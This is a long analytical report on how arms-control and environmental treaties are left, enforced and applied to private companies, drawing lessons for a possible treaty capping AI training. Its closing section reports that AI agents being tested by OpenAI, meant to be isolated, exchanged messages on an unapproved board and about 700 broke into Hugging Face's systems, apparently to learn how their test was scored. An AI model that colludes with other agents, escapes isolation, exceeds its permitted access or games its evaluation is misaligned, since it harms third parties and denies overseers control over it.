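When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped taking part in monitoring but said it would respect the limits on warheads. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, since the treaty provides for withdrawal but not suspension, and then withheld its own data.

If Russia had fully withdrawn from New START, the United States would have been free to add warheads after three months' notice. By suspending its participation instead, Russia avoided this and lost little beyond the data it had been receiving about American forces. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Biden and Putin had agreed in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

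### The case for an easy exit

Treaties have withdrawal clauses because governments want them. "Exit, No Exit", a 2010 article by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, examined the withdrawal terms of 86 international agreements and supports the view that states are more willing to join agreements they can leave. A government that isn't sure how a limit will affect it takes a smaller risk by signing if it can withdraw later.

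Few states have used the withdrawal clauses in the big treaties. North Korea is the only state to have used the NPT's, and no state has used the BWC's. This is weaker evidence than it looks that such clauses do little harm, because most members of both treaties never wanted the weapons. The ABM Treaty restrained two governments that did want missile defences, and it lasted thirty years before one of them withdrew.

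The threat to leave can also get the other parties to change their behavior. Three days before Trump announced the INF exit, his administration gave a year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets what national post offices pay one another to deliver foreign mail. It complained that the rates made it cheaper to post a small parcel from China than from one American city to another. In September 2019 the members agreed to change the rates, and the United States stayed. The other members badly wanted to keep the United States in the postal system. Russia did not want the INF Treaty as much, and with NATO promising not to put new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, Russia had less to fear from the treaty's end than the Soviet Union had in 1987.

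### Four months' notice for AI?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how an agreement to cap AI training should end. He surveyed nine agreements on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none of them sets conditions under which the whole treaty stops because it has done its job. They mostly provide for one state that wants to leave early. (His summary gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but its Article X says three.)

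Finke thinks an AI agreement needs more than that, because a limit on compute is only a stand-in for the danger. He proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the cap. If the parties can't accept the organisation's conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He concedes that developers who expect the cap to lapse on a fixed date will spend the intervening years preparing to exceed it.

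He would also let a party leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries, and a state outside it that obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The parties must be free to respond in time. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Most of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied required longer notice.

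The figure holds up fairly well in the case he designed it for. The record he cites matches xAI's first cluster in Memphis, which the company says it built in 122 days with 100,000 Nvidia chips. A cluster that size would finish the example run of 10^26 operations in about a month, so the outside state would reach the cap about five months after it started to build. If the parties noticed at once and gave notice the same day, they would be free a month before that. If they needed two months to notice and agree, they would be a month late, but this would not be disastrous, since the outsider would only have reached the level the parties were already allowed.

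The reference AI agreement has a different problem, because each party's main worry is the other. It caps training runs but doesn't limit data centres, so a government planning to leave could build one before giving notice. Suppose it spent a year building a gigawatt-scale site and gave notice on the day the site opened. Finke puts the fastest planned construction at that scale at twelve months. If the other government had nothing comparable and started building when it got the notice, it would be eight months from finishing when the cap came off four months later. A twelve-month notice period would close that gap.

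Neither country might have to build anything, since both could switch the large clusters that serve their customers to training. Four months' notice might then be ample for construction but too short for an inspector to find out what the other side had prepared. Short notice protects the parties against outsiders, but they need longer notice to protect them against each other. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state could build frontier AI, but its absence seems unlikely to keep the United States or China in the treaty for long.

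A much stricter draft treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Under Article XV, a state must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips before it leaves. The remaining members may still act against it afterward if they have credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence. This would remove most of the reward for leaving, but also most of what governments value in the right to leave. A state that distrusted the others enough to leave would be unlikely to give up its chips first.

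How much an exit would hurt the violator depends on which country cheated. Finke assumes Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. A cap holds back the leader more than the follower, so the follower has more to lose when it ends. If China cheated, the threat of an American exit might therefore be enough to make it comply, whereas the United States would have less to fear from a Chinese exit. Either threat is less credible if the government making it believes an uncapped race would endanger its own people, because the other side can tell that government would rather stay in the treaty.

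### A company leaves its own promise

Anthropic, an AI company, made a similar choice, though no treaty was involved. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

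Anthropic was not responding to cheating, since no competitor had broken a promise to it. Its reason was closer to the Baltic states' reason for leaving the landmine ban, because it was bound by a commitment its rivals had not made. The new condition works much like a withdrawal clause. Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, as a government decides whether events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it does not have to give anyone notice.

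## When has enforcement worked, and what was different?

Governments have sometimes stayed in an agreement and got a violator to comply. To learn why some attempts succeed, Koch and colleagues asked the same twelve questions about four cases: German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's disarmament after 1991, and North Korea's nuclear programme up to 2009. They asked what kind of government had cheated, whether it had accepted the agreement freely, how easily it could hide what was banned, who responded and how, and which side cared more about the outcome.

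Only the radar case ended in peaceful compliance. Germany's violations helped bring on the Second World War, North Korea built its bombs, and it took an invasion to establish that Iraq had already got rid of most of its weapons. Koch and colleagues concluded that authoritarian governments cheat more than democracies, that governments tend to break agreements forced on them, and that the threat of military action was the most effective pressure in three of the cases. They also think two-party agreements are easier to enforce than large ones. They suspect that the balance of stakes and resolve matters most, and that balance was different in the radar case, where the two governments were about equally determined for years and Washington held out longer.

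Four cases can't support that many lessons. Koch and colleagues concede that the sample might look skewed, since every case involves a violation. They reply that agreements nobody has ever violated are rare, but a treaty that a few members have broken may still have restrained others. The finding about two-party agreements rests on a single success. Fourteen months after the study appeared, the INF Treaty, also between two parties, ended with the Russian missile still in service.

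The institute that published the study is also sceptical of arms control. The study's first recommendation is to avoid agreements that don't serve the national interest, and Koch and colleagues doubt that the ABM Treaty served America's. They quote Colin Gray, a co-founder of the institute, who argued that arms control is achievable only between states that don't need it. Even so, their account of Krasnoyarsk draws on declassified records from both governments, and other sources support most of it.

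### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles. Such a defence would need large radars to track incoming warheads. Each radar took five to seven years to build and was impossible to hide from satellites, so the negotiators wrote rules that would expose a forbidden defence early. The rules allowed new early warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward.

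In July 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings was to be about 80 metres tall. Analysts thought work had begun a year or two earlier.

Soviet officials had known that the site would break the treaty. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes two former Soviet arms control experts, who say the military wanted to close a gap in its warning network. A legal site at Norilsk, in the Arctic, was rejected because of the cost of building in brutal weather without the necessary infrastructure. According to Koch and colleagues, Moscow expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and dismiss it as a technicality. Some Pentagon officials believed it was meant to help run a nationwide missile defence.

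Moscow first claimed that the radar would track objects in space, and that nobody could judge it until it was working. But a space-tracking radar faces upward, and this one faced the horizon. Americans who usually defended arms control rejected this claim too. Paul Warnke, Jimmy Carter's arms control director, told Congress that the radar was a violation, and the former defence secretary Robert McNamara said so in print. There had never been that kind of agreement about the yellow rain charge. Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet official, wrote in a December 1986 note, since published by the National Security Archive, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty.

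For six years Washington demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, and Moscow kept offering something less. In 1985 it proposed to stop work if the United States stopped modernising its own radars in Greenland and England. In November 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, the defence minister and the head of the KGB signed a memorandum, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, now published by the National Security Archive. As a last resort, it suggested dismantling the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. Moscow made a similar offer in public the next summer, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In September 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed turning the site into an international space centre.

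American threats were less consistent than American demands. In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that compliance with past agreements was "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty. His administration apparently never considered economic sanctions. In August 1988 the Pentagon wanted to declare a material breach, which could have led the United States to leave the ABM Treaty, but the State Department objected and Reagan never did so. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) kept open the option of declaring a breach. It also said that no treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons was possible while the radar stood. Gorbachev badly wanted that treaty, START, because he hoped to improve relations with the West and spend less on the military.

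By then each side was worried about how backing down would look. An ambassador said in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* that the radar had become "very much a matter of 'face'". In September 1988 two American officials, Nitze and Timbie, told Secretary of State George Shultz in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* that only two antennas and the buildings that held them had to go. The power supply and other structures could stay, the Soviets could find another use for the site, and the two governments could issue a statement expressing satisfaction with the ABM Treaty.

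A year later Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the radar would come down without conditions. On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), he implied that the military had misled the country's leaders. Koch and colleagues find this hard to believe, since Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum, but the claim let the new leadership treat the radar as somebody else's mistake. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* pointed out that the admission also helped Moscow by removing one of Washington's arguments for building missile defences.

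The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that dismantling had begun by May 1990. Washington had privately decided not to hold up START if the work made reasonable progress, and the two countries signed the treaty in July 1991. In 1992 the United States agreed that Russia could turn what was left into a furniture factory. Nobody seems to have done so, and satellite photographs from 2017 show that the radar is gone.

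Koch and colleagues credit American firmness first and Gorbachev second. The two are hard to rank, because Washington had pressed his predecessors for less than two years, and Gorbachev himself tried to keep the radar for four. His decision was easier because the radar was unfinished, so the Soviet Union gave up something it had never used. The delay also did the United States little harm, because an unfinished radar could not help the Soviet military. Russia, by contrast, deployed the 9M729 missile while the two governments argued about it.

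### Allies who wanted the bomb

The United States had much more to withhold from South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea's President Park Chung-hee began to consider nuclear weapons when the Nixon administration planned to withdraw American troops, according to *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020). He authorised a programme in late 1974 and arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The first American intelligence about the plan dates from that autumn, according to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017).

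In June 1975 Park told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost American nuclear protection. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, led the effort to get him to cancel the French contract, and the National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions* shows that Canada and France helped. In a memorandum in the archive's collection, American officials argued for keeping up the pressure because they detected "an element of bluff" in Seoul's position.

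American pressure stopped South Korea's nuclear weapons programme but not every experiment. Park ended the French talks in January 1976 and suspended the programme that December, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, although some work continued. In 1982, President Chun Doo-hwan's government closed the institutes involved, and South Korean scientists secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium, which the government disclosed only in 2004.

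Taiwan took longer. IAEA inspectors found signs of weapons work, and in September 1976 Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised not to build reprocessing facilities, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). The United States still had to confront his government secretly in 1976, 1977 and 1978, and the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* notes that even this dependent ally left Washington unsure whether it had stopped.

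In the late 1980s Taiwan tried again to set up a secret plant for separating plutonium. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who was informing the CIA, left for the United States in January 1988. Washington then pressured Taiwan into closing the research reactor that could have supplied the plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* adds that Washington had also sought to remove the reactor's used fuel and had kept track of Taiwanese scientists through legal cooperation.

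*The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr 2007) calls this a successful and mostly secret campaign. Secrecy helped because neither government had to back down in public. Both also depended on the United States to defend them against a hostile neighbour, and no other great power was likely to replace it. Pakistan depended on American aid in the 1980s too, but Washington needed Pakistan's supply route into Afghanistan.

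### Deterrence leaves no case to study

In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions on nuclear programmes much more likely. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College (not the Miller who wrote *Hard Times for Arms Control*), argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have rarely stopped a weapons programme since then, but that the threat of them has kept other governments from starting one. Leaders who would lose American trade, aid or protection decide not to begin. Those who begin anyway usually have little to lose, so the sanctions that are imposed fall on the governments least likely to give in.

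In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's later book, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann reports that sanctions succeeded against programmes already under way in only three of 22 cases. He compares judging sanctions by that figure to judging traffic laws by counting speeding tickets and ignoring the drivers who never speed. Miller thinks imposed sanctions can work when they surprise the violator. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before American laws made sanctions likely, and Iran and Iraq faced broader sanctions than they expected.

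Suppose that 20 governments want a bomb. Twelve never start building one under the threat of sanctions, and sanctions stop one of the eight that do. A list of sanctions cases would show one success in eight, or about 13%, even though 13 of the 20 governments, or 65%, gave up. If six of the 12 would have lost interest anyway, the threat and the sanctions together stopped seven of the remaining 14, or 50%. The true effect depends on how many would have lost interest anyway, which nobody can observe.

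This makes Miller's theory hard to test. He compared countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and found the pattern even when he allowed for NPT membership. His reviewers still questioned how much of it to attribute to sanctions. Suppliers began coordinating their nuclear export controls at about the same time, and Andrew Coe argues that the Soviet Union was discouraging its own allies from getting the bomb. Reagan's treatment of Pakistan should also have weakened the threat of sanctions, yet few dependent states started programmes afterwards. Perhaps they saw Pakistan as an exception, or something else was holding them back.

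These doubts are about what caused the restraint. They don't remove the basic problem with lists of violations, which affects both the seven cases in this report's first section and the four that Koch and colleagues studied.

### Why Libya gave up its weapons

After joining the NPT, Libya secretly bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan's network. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached British intelligence and offered to discuss their weapons. That October, Western governments diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. American aircraft flew out the most sensitive nuclear equipment a month later.

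American officials have disagreed about why Libya agreed to give up its weapons programmes. Members of the Bush administration credited the war in Iraq, where American soldiers had captured Saddam Hussein six days before Libya's announcement. Flynt Leverett, who had worked on the Middle East in Bush's White House, credited an explicit offer to lift American sanctions. Martin Indyk, a Clinton administration official, wrote that Libya had already offered to give up the programmes in secret talks in 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade it. Clinton's officials had put the offer aside while they dealt with the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock reviewed the case in 2005 and emphasised the mix of credible force and diplomacy, and Libya's economic weakness.

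Libya's 1999 offer is good evidence that it wanted a deal before the war, though the war may explain the timing. Libya also gave up less than it appeared to, because it had not produced any highly enriched uranium and much of what it had bought was still in crates.

In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, who was killed. The new government found chemical weapons that he had never declared. North Korea's foreign ministry said during the bombing that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave it defenceless, so NATO's intervention may have made it harder to persuade other countries to disarm. Reliable sanctions relief also matters, and Miller (2019) recommends that governments make it prompt and meaningful, and that they consider putting nuclear weapons ahead of other disputes with the same country.

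### The missing CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 environmental treaty, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It offers poorer members money to switch to substitutes and bans trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. When a member doesn't comply, a committee usually agrees on a plan with its government. When Russia could not meet its 1996 deadline, the other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals while donors paid to close the factories making them. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000.

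A harder case concerned CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam. All countries were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012, and they suspected new production in eastern Asia. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using the chemical, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China.

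Chinese officials disputed the scale of the problem, but they inspected factories, seized illegal chemicals and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase. No government had imposed sanctions on China. The evidence was hard to dismiss because scientists in several countries could measure the air for themselves. Beijing also gained little from the cheating, which mainly saved some companies money.

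This case fits the Chayeses' managerial view better than any of the weapons cases do. China could enforce the rule against its own companies without admitting that the state had broken it. It remains unclear where all the illegal gas was made, or how much is still trapped in foam and will leak later.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares these five successes with two failures, Pakistan and North Korea.

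| Case | Dependence on the enforcer | Evidence | Value of the forbidden thing | Way out that saved face | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar | Low, but Moscow wanted START | Clear | Modest | Blaming the military | Gorbachev, 1985 |
| South Korea | Very high | Clear to Washington | High | Quiet cancellation | After the main concession |
| Taiwan | Very high | Good, with an informant | High | Mostly secret pressure | New president in 1988 |
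| Libya | Moderate, through oil sanctions | Clear after the ship's seizure | Modest by 2003 | Return to normal relations | None |
| CFC-11 in China | Low | Clear | Low | Blaming companies | None |
| Pakistan | High, but Washington needed it too | Clear to Washington | Very high | None that mattered | New leaders kept the programme |
| North Korea | Low on Washington, high on China | Clear by 1993 | Very high | Aid and reactors offered in 1994 | Son succeeded father |

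Enforcers had good evidence in both the successes and the failures, so evidence alone was not enough. A change of government helped in the Soviet case but wasn't necessary in Libya. The successes and failures differ most in how much the government valued the weapon, though South Korea and Taiwan show that extreme dependence on the United States can outweigh a high value. This comparison is partly circular, because one of the best signs of how much a government valued a weapon is whether it gave it up. Success can also be judged too early. Syria surrendered its declared chemicals in 2014, but Assad had kept part of his arsenal.

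### Would an AI agreement meet these conditions?

Most countries depend on a few foreign suppliers for advanced AI chips. A smaller state that hosted a forbidden training run for a foreign company would be almost as exposed to American pressure as Taiwan was in 1976. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that civil reactors attract monitoring and make countries more vulnerable to sanctions. Legal chip sales could do the same for AI, because buyers would have more to lose. But the leverage would be weaker, because a typical power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, while a chip can keep working for years after its supplier stops selling to the owner.

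If this pressure kept smaller countries from ever trying, the agreement's record would not show it, as Miller's theory predicts. China and the United States would be harder to influence. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, which is building substitutes, and China has little influence over the foreign companies that supply the United States. In this respect, both parties to the reference agreement look more like the Soviet Union than South Korea. The prospect of a new treaty swayed Gorbachev, so an AI agreement might do better if it delivered its benefits in stages, so that each government always had something left to gain.

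The biggest obstacle is the value of what the treaty would forbid. Both governments see advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, which makes it closer to Pakistan's bomb than to a radar or a cheap foaming agent. But the value of cheating is only the difference between a model trained above the cap and the best legal one. A high cap would shrink that difference, but the treaty would then restrict less. Better training methods might also shrink it by giving developers a legal substitute for size, so the agreement could become easier to keep while doing less good.

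The ABM Treaty also made the breach visible years before it could matter, because a radar in the wrong place was illegal while it was still under construction. A training run breaks the cap only once it passes the threshold, when the model may be almost finished. Parties to an AI agreement could copy the ABM rule by banning new data centres above a certain size unless they are on an agreed list. This would catch a purpose-built site earlier, but not a training run on clusters that already serve customers.

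Restoring compliance would be harder for AI than it was at Krasnoyarsk. Nitze and Timbie could list the antennas and buildings that had to be removed, and satellite images could confirm their removal. If a government agreed to delete a forbidden model, inspectors could watch it erase one copy but could not be sure that no others existed. The parties might instead agree that a violator would have to accept a lower cap for several years. Inspectors could check that more easily, and the violator would lose something even if it had kept a copy of the model. The parties would have to agree on such a penalty in advance, and Koch and colleagues advise governments to plan responses to likely violations before they sign.

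Giving a violator a way to save face would be easier. The treaty commission could handle a first breach confidentially, as Washington did with Taiwan, and let the violator call it an accounting error while correcting it. But nobody can plan for a change of government. A new American president might blame a predecessor and comply, or might leave the agreement, as Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran.

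A government could also blame one of its companies, as Beijing could over CFC-11. The other side would have to believe that the company acted without permission, which is more plausible for a foam factory than for a laboratory whose work the government considers vital to national security.

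## Who answers when a private company breaks the rules?

A government that blames one of its companies for a violation is making a legal claim as well as a political one. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a panel of experts elected by the UN General Assembly, published articles on when a state is responsible for what people and companies do. The General Assembly took note of the articles but did not make them a treaty. Most lawyers regard them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

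### When a company's act counts as the state's

A state answers for the actions of every part of its government, central or local. In 1999 Arizona executed a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, although the International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution. The Court had said that Arizona's governor had to respect the country's international commitments. The United States would also answer for a governor who approved an AI training run that a treaty prohibited.

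A state is responsible even for officials who disobey it, if they are using their official position. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible for two army officers who had tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, then taken him to a barracks and shot him.

A state doesn't answer for a person or company just because they live or trade on its territory. But if a law gives a company public powers, the state answers for how the company uses them. In the International Law Commission's example, a railway company with its own police acts for the state when it polices but not when it sells tickets.

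The state is also responsible for conduct that it orders, directs or controls, but control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed and supported the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. It did not hold the United States responsible for all their abuses, because nobody had shown that American officials had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test, though that case concerned one man's criminal liability rather than a state's responsibility.

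Under the stricter test, the accuser would need evidence that officials had used their influence to bring about the particular run that exceeded the cap. The American government would not be responsible merely because it was the company's biggest customer. Owning the company isn't enough either, which matters for Chinese companies with state investors.

Finally, a state can become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterward. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the seizure was not at first Iran's act. It became Iran's when Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue and other officials backed him. The Commission adds that a state must clearly accept the conduct as its own, and that general approval is not enough. A government that took over a company's forbidden model for its armed forces would come close to meeting that standard.

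### The duty to prevent

Iran had broken the law before Khomeini spoke, because it had failed to protect the embassy. This is a separate duty, which lawyers call due diligence. A government must take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms and to punish those who cause them, but it doesn't have to succeed.

Due diligence helps when nobody can prove who did something. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because Albania watched that stretch of coast so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had not warned the ships. A government that monitored its large data centres closely would find it hard to claim that it had missed a three-month training run. But this reasoning also gives governments a reason to monitor less closely, unless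 the treaty requires them to monitor.

The parties to the reference AI agreement could avoid most of these arguments by making a specific guarantee, which would take precedence over the Commission's rules. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, for example, each member is responsible for its country's activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and supervise. An AI agreement could likewise make each government responsible for any run above the cap on its territory or by its companies abroad, whoever ordered it.

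### From the treaty to the company

A treaty between governments can't be used to fine a company, so weapons treaties require their members to pass laws. Article VII of the CWC is stricter about this than Article IV of the BWC. Under the CWC, each member must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids to states, and must apply that law to its own citizens abroad. It must also set up a national authority and report these measures to the OPCW. The BWC requires members only to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work, and doesn't require them to report on those measures.

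A scandal in the late 1980s showed why such laws were needed. The West German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a poison gas factory at Rabta, south of Tripoli, and disguised it on paper as a medicine factory in Hong Kong. The West German government at first dismissed American accusations, then had to admit they were well founded. The head of the company was sentenced to five years in prison in 1990, and Germany tightened its export laws. No treaty then forbade Libya to own such a factory or Germans to build one, so only German law could be used against the company.

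### The Khan network

The most damaging private breach of the nuclear rules began in the Netherlands. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked there from 1972 for a company that supplied Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges. According to *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), his employers had him translate secret centrifuge documents and let him visit the enrichment plant without clearance. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, apparently with centrifuge designs and a list of about a hundred suppliers.

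Most of the suppliers were willing to sell. Dutch officials asked two companies not to deliver 6,200 unfinished centrifuge tubes to Pakistan, but had no export ban to invoke, and the companies delivered them. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for stealing centrifuge information. An appeal court dismissed the case two years later because he had never properly received the summons.

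By then Khan was ordering about twice as many parts as Pakistan needed, which Western intelligence services could not explain. He was turning his purchasing network into a sales network. Iran bought from the network in 1987 and again in the 1990s, when Khan's Sri Lankan associate Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir arranged to send it two containers of used centrifuges for about $3 million.

Libya wanted far more, ordering 10,000 centrifuges with about a hundred different parts each, so the network had to find about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, point out that normally only states or large corporations deliver a complete enrichment plant. Libya also bought a bomb design, apparently Chinese, that came with handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. According to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British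 defence institute RUSI, the CIA thought Libya had paid $100 million for everything, but Libyan officials said $200 million.

At least six workshops made or assembled parts for the Libyan order. SCOPE, a Malaysian factory, agreed in December 2001 to make 25,000 aluminium parts for $13 million. Turkish companies assembled motors and power supplies, and Tradefin, a South African company, built the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and draws it off. The workshops sent most of their goods to Dubai under false papers, and the network repacked them there for Libya.

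Many individual parts were legal to export, and traders kept others just below the limits that required a licence. Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE's employees thought they were working for the gas industry in Dubai, though American officials reportedly doubted this. In such a network, a workshop can help build a bomb without its workers knowing.

American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000, but let it run for three more years. The *BBC China*, the ship whose seizure helped persuade Libya to disarm, was carrying parts from SCOPE when it made an unscheduled stop in the Italian port of Taranto on 4 October 2003. The seizure let Washington and London show what they knew without revealing their informants. IAEA inspectors were also finding traces of enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuges, which led them to Pakistan.

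Early in 2004 Colin Powell called Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, and warned him that Washington was about to go public. Khan confessed on television that February and said the government had not authorised his sales. Musharraf pardoned him within a day and placed him under house arrest. According to NTI, the pardon was in return for Khan's cooperation with Pakistani investigators.

### Who paid

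The IAEA had traced the network to 30 companies in 30 countries by March 2006. Breivik and Toft counted only about fifteen people in eight countries who had been charged by February 2007.

| Person | Part in the network | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Ran the network from Pakistan | Pardon, then house arrest until 2009 |
| Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir | Organised sales and payments from Dubai | Malaysia held him without trial, then released him |
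| Gotthard Lerch, German | Supplied vacuum equipment | Five and a half years, most of it already served or on probation |
| Gerhard Wisser, German | Had equipment for Libya built in South Africa | 18 years, suspended |
| Friedrich, Marco and Urs Tinner, Swiss | Supplied parts, and Urs worked at SCOPE | 24 to 50 months, but no further time in prison |
| Henk Slebos, Dutch | Exported equipment to Pakistan | Four months and a fine at his trial in 2005 |
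| Rainer Vollmerich, German | Shipped goods to Pakistan through South Africa | Just over seven years |

Prosecutors struggled mainly because the evidence was in other countries or in secret files. German law allowed up to 15 years in prison for serious cases, but prosecutors could not prove that Lerch knew his equipment was for Libyan weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*. Four countries had not answered German requests for help. Switzerland asked Washington for information about the Tinners and got none, and the Swiss government then destroyed some of the family's files. Urs Tinner later said he had worked for the CIA. When the Swiss court sentenced the family in 2012, all three were free to leave because of a plea bargain and the time they had already spent in custody, according to The Express Tribune's *Switzerland sentences three AQ Khan network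 affiliates* (2012).

Intelligence services also preferred watching suspects to arresting them. In the 1970s, American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan because they wanted to learn more about his contacts. An AI agreement would depend on similar intelligence sources, and a government might again give up a trial to protect an informant.

### Was Khan a private person?

Pakistan's government has always said that Khan acted alone and for his own profit. This is hard to believe for the years before March 2001, when he ran a state laboratory guarded by the army. He could use cargo planes, and customs officers didn't inspect his goods. Iran received centrifuges that Pakistan's own programme had retired. At an arms fair in Karachi in 2000, staff from his laboratory handed out brochures for nuclear equipment and told visitors that the government had approved everything for export.

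The rule from the Caire case would make Pakistan responsible for sales that Khan arranged using the means his office gave him, even if he had disobeyed orders. The government had a better defence for the Malaysian parts, because SCOPE's contract dates from after Khan's dismissal. But it could still be accused of failing to prevent that deal, since Musharraf admitted in 2005 that he had long suspected Khan.

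None of this had much legal effect, because Pakistan was outside the NPT. Pakistani investigators questioned around twenty people from the laboratory, but none stood trial. The IAEA could question Khan only in writing, through the government. In 2008 he withdrew his confession and said that Musharraf had made him a "scapegoat", though by then he had his own reasons to blame the government. The United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and named it a major ally in 2004, within months of the confession. Washington did not sanction Khan and a dozen of his associates until January 2009.

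The Security Council tightened the law in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state, whatever treaties it has joined, to forbid private groups and individuals to make, acquire or trade in weapons of mass destruction, and to maintain effective export controls. Pakistan, which then had a seat on the Council, voted for it. A committee collects reports on what governments have done but can't punish those that do little. RUSI found in 2023 that no network quite like Khan's had appeared since, though this may be due as much to a shortage of buyers as to the resolution. Iran and North Korea have kept buying parts abroad through their own networks.

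### A company's agents

Khan's customers were governments that wanted a weapon. In AI, companies do most of the frontier work, and in the summer of 2026 events inside one of them got far ahead of its managers, let alone its government.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents whose hacking skills were being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI agent is a model that can use software and carry out tasks by itself. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company worked out on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, that its agents had probably carried it out.

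METR, a research group that tests AI models, published an independent investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

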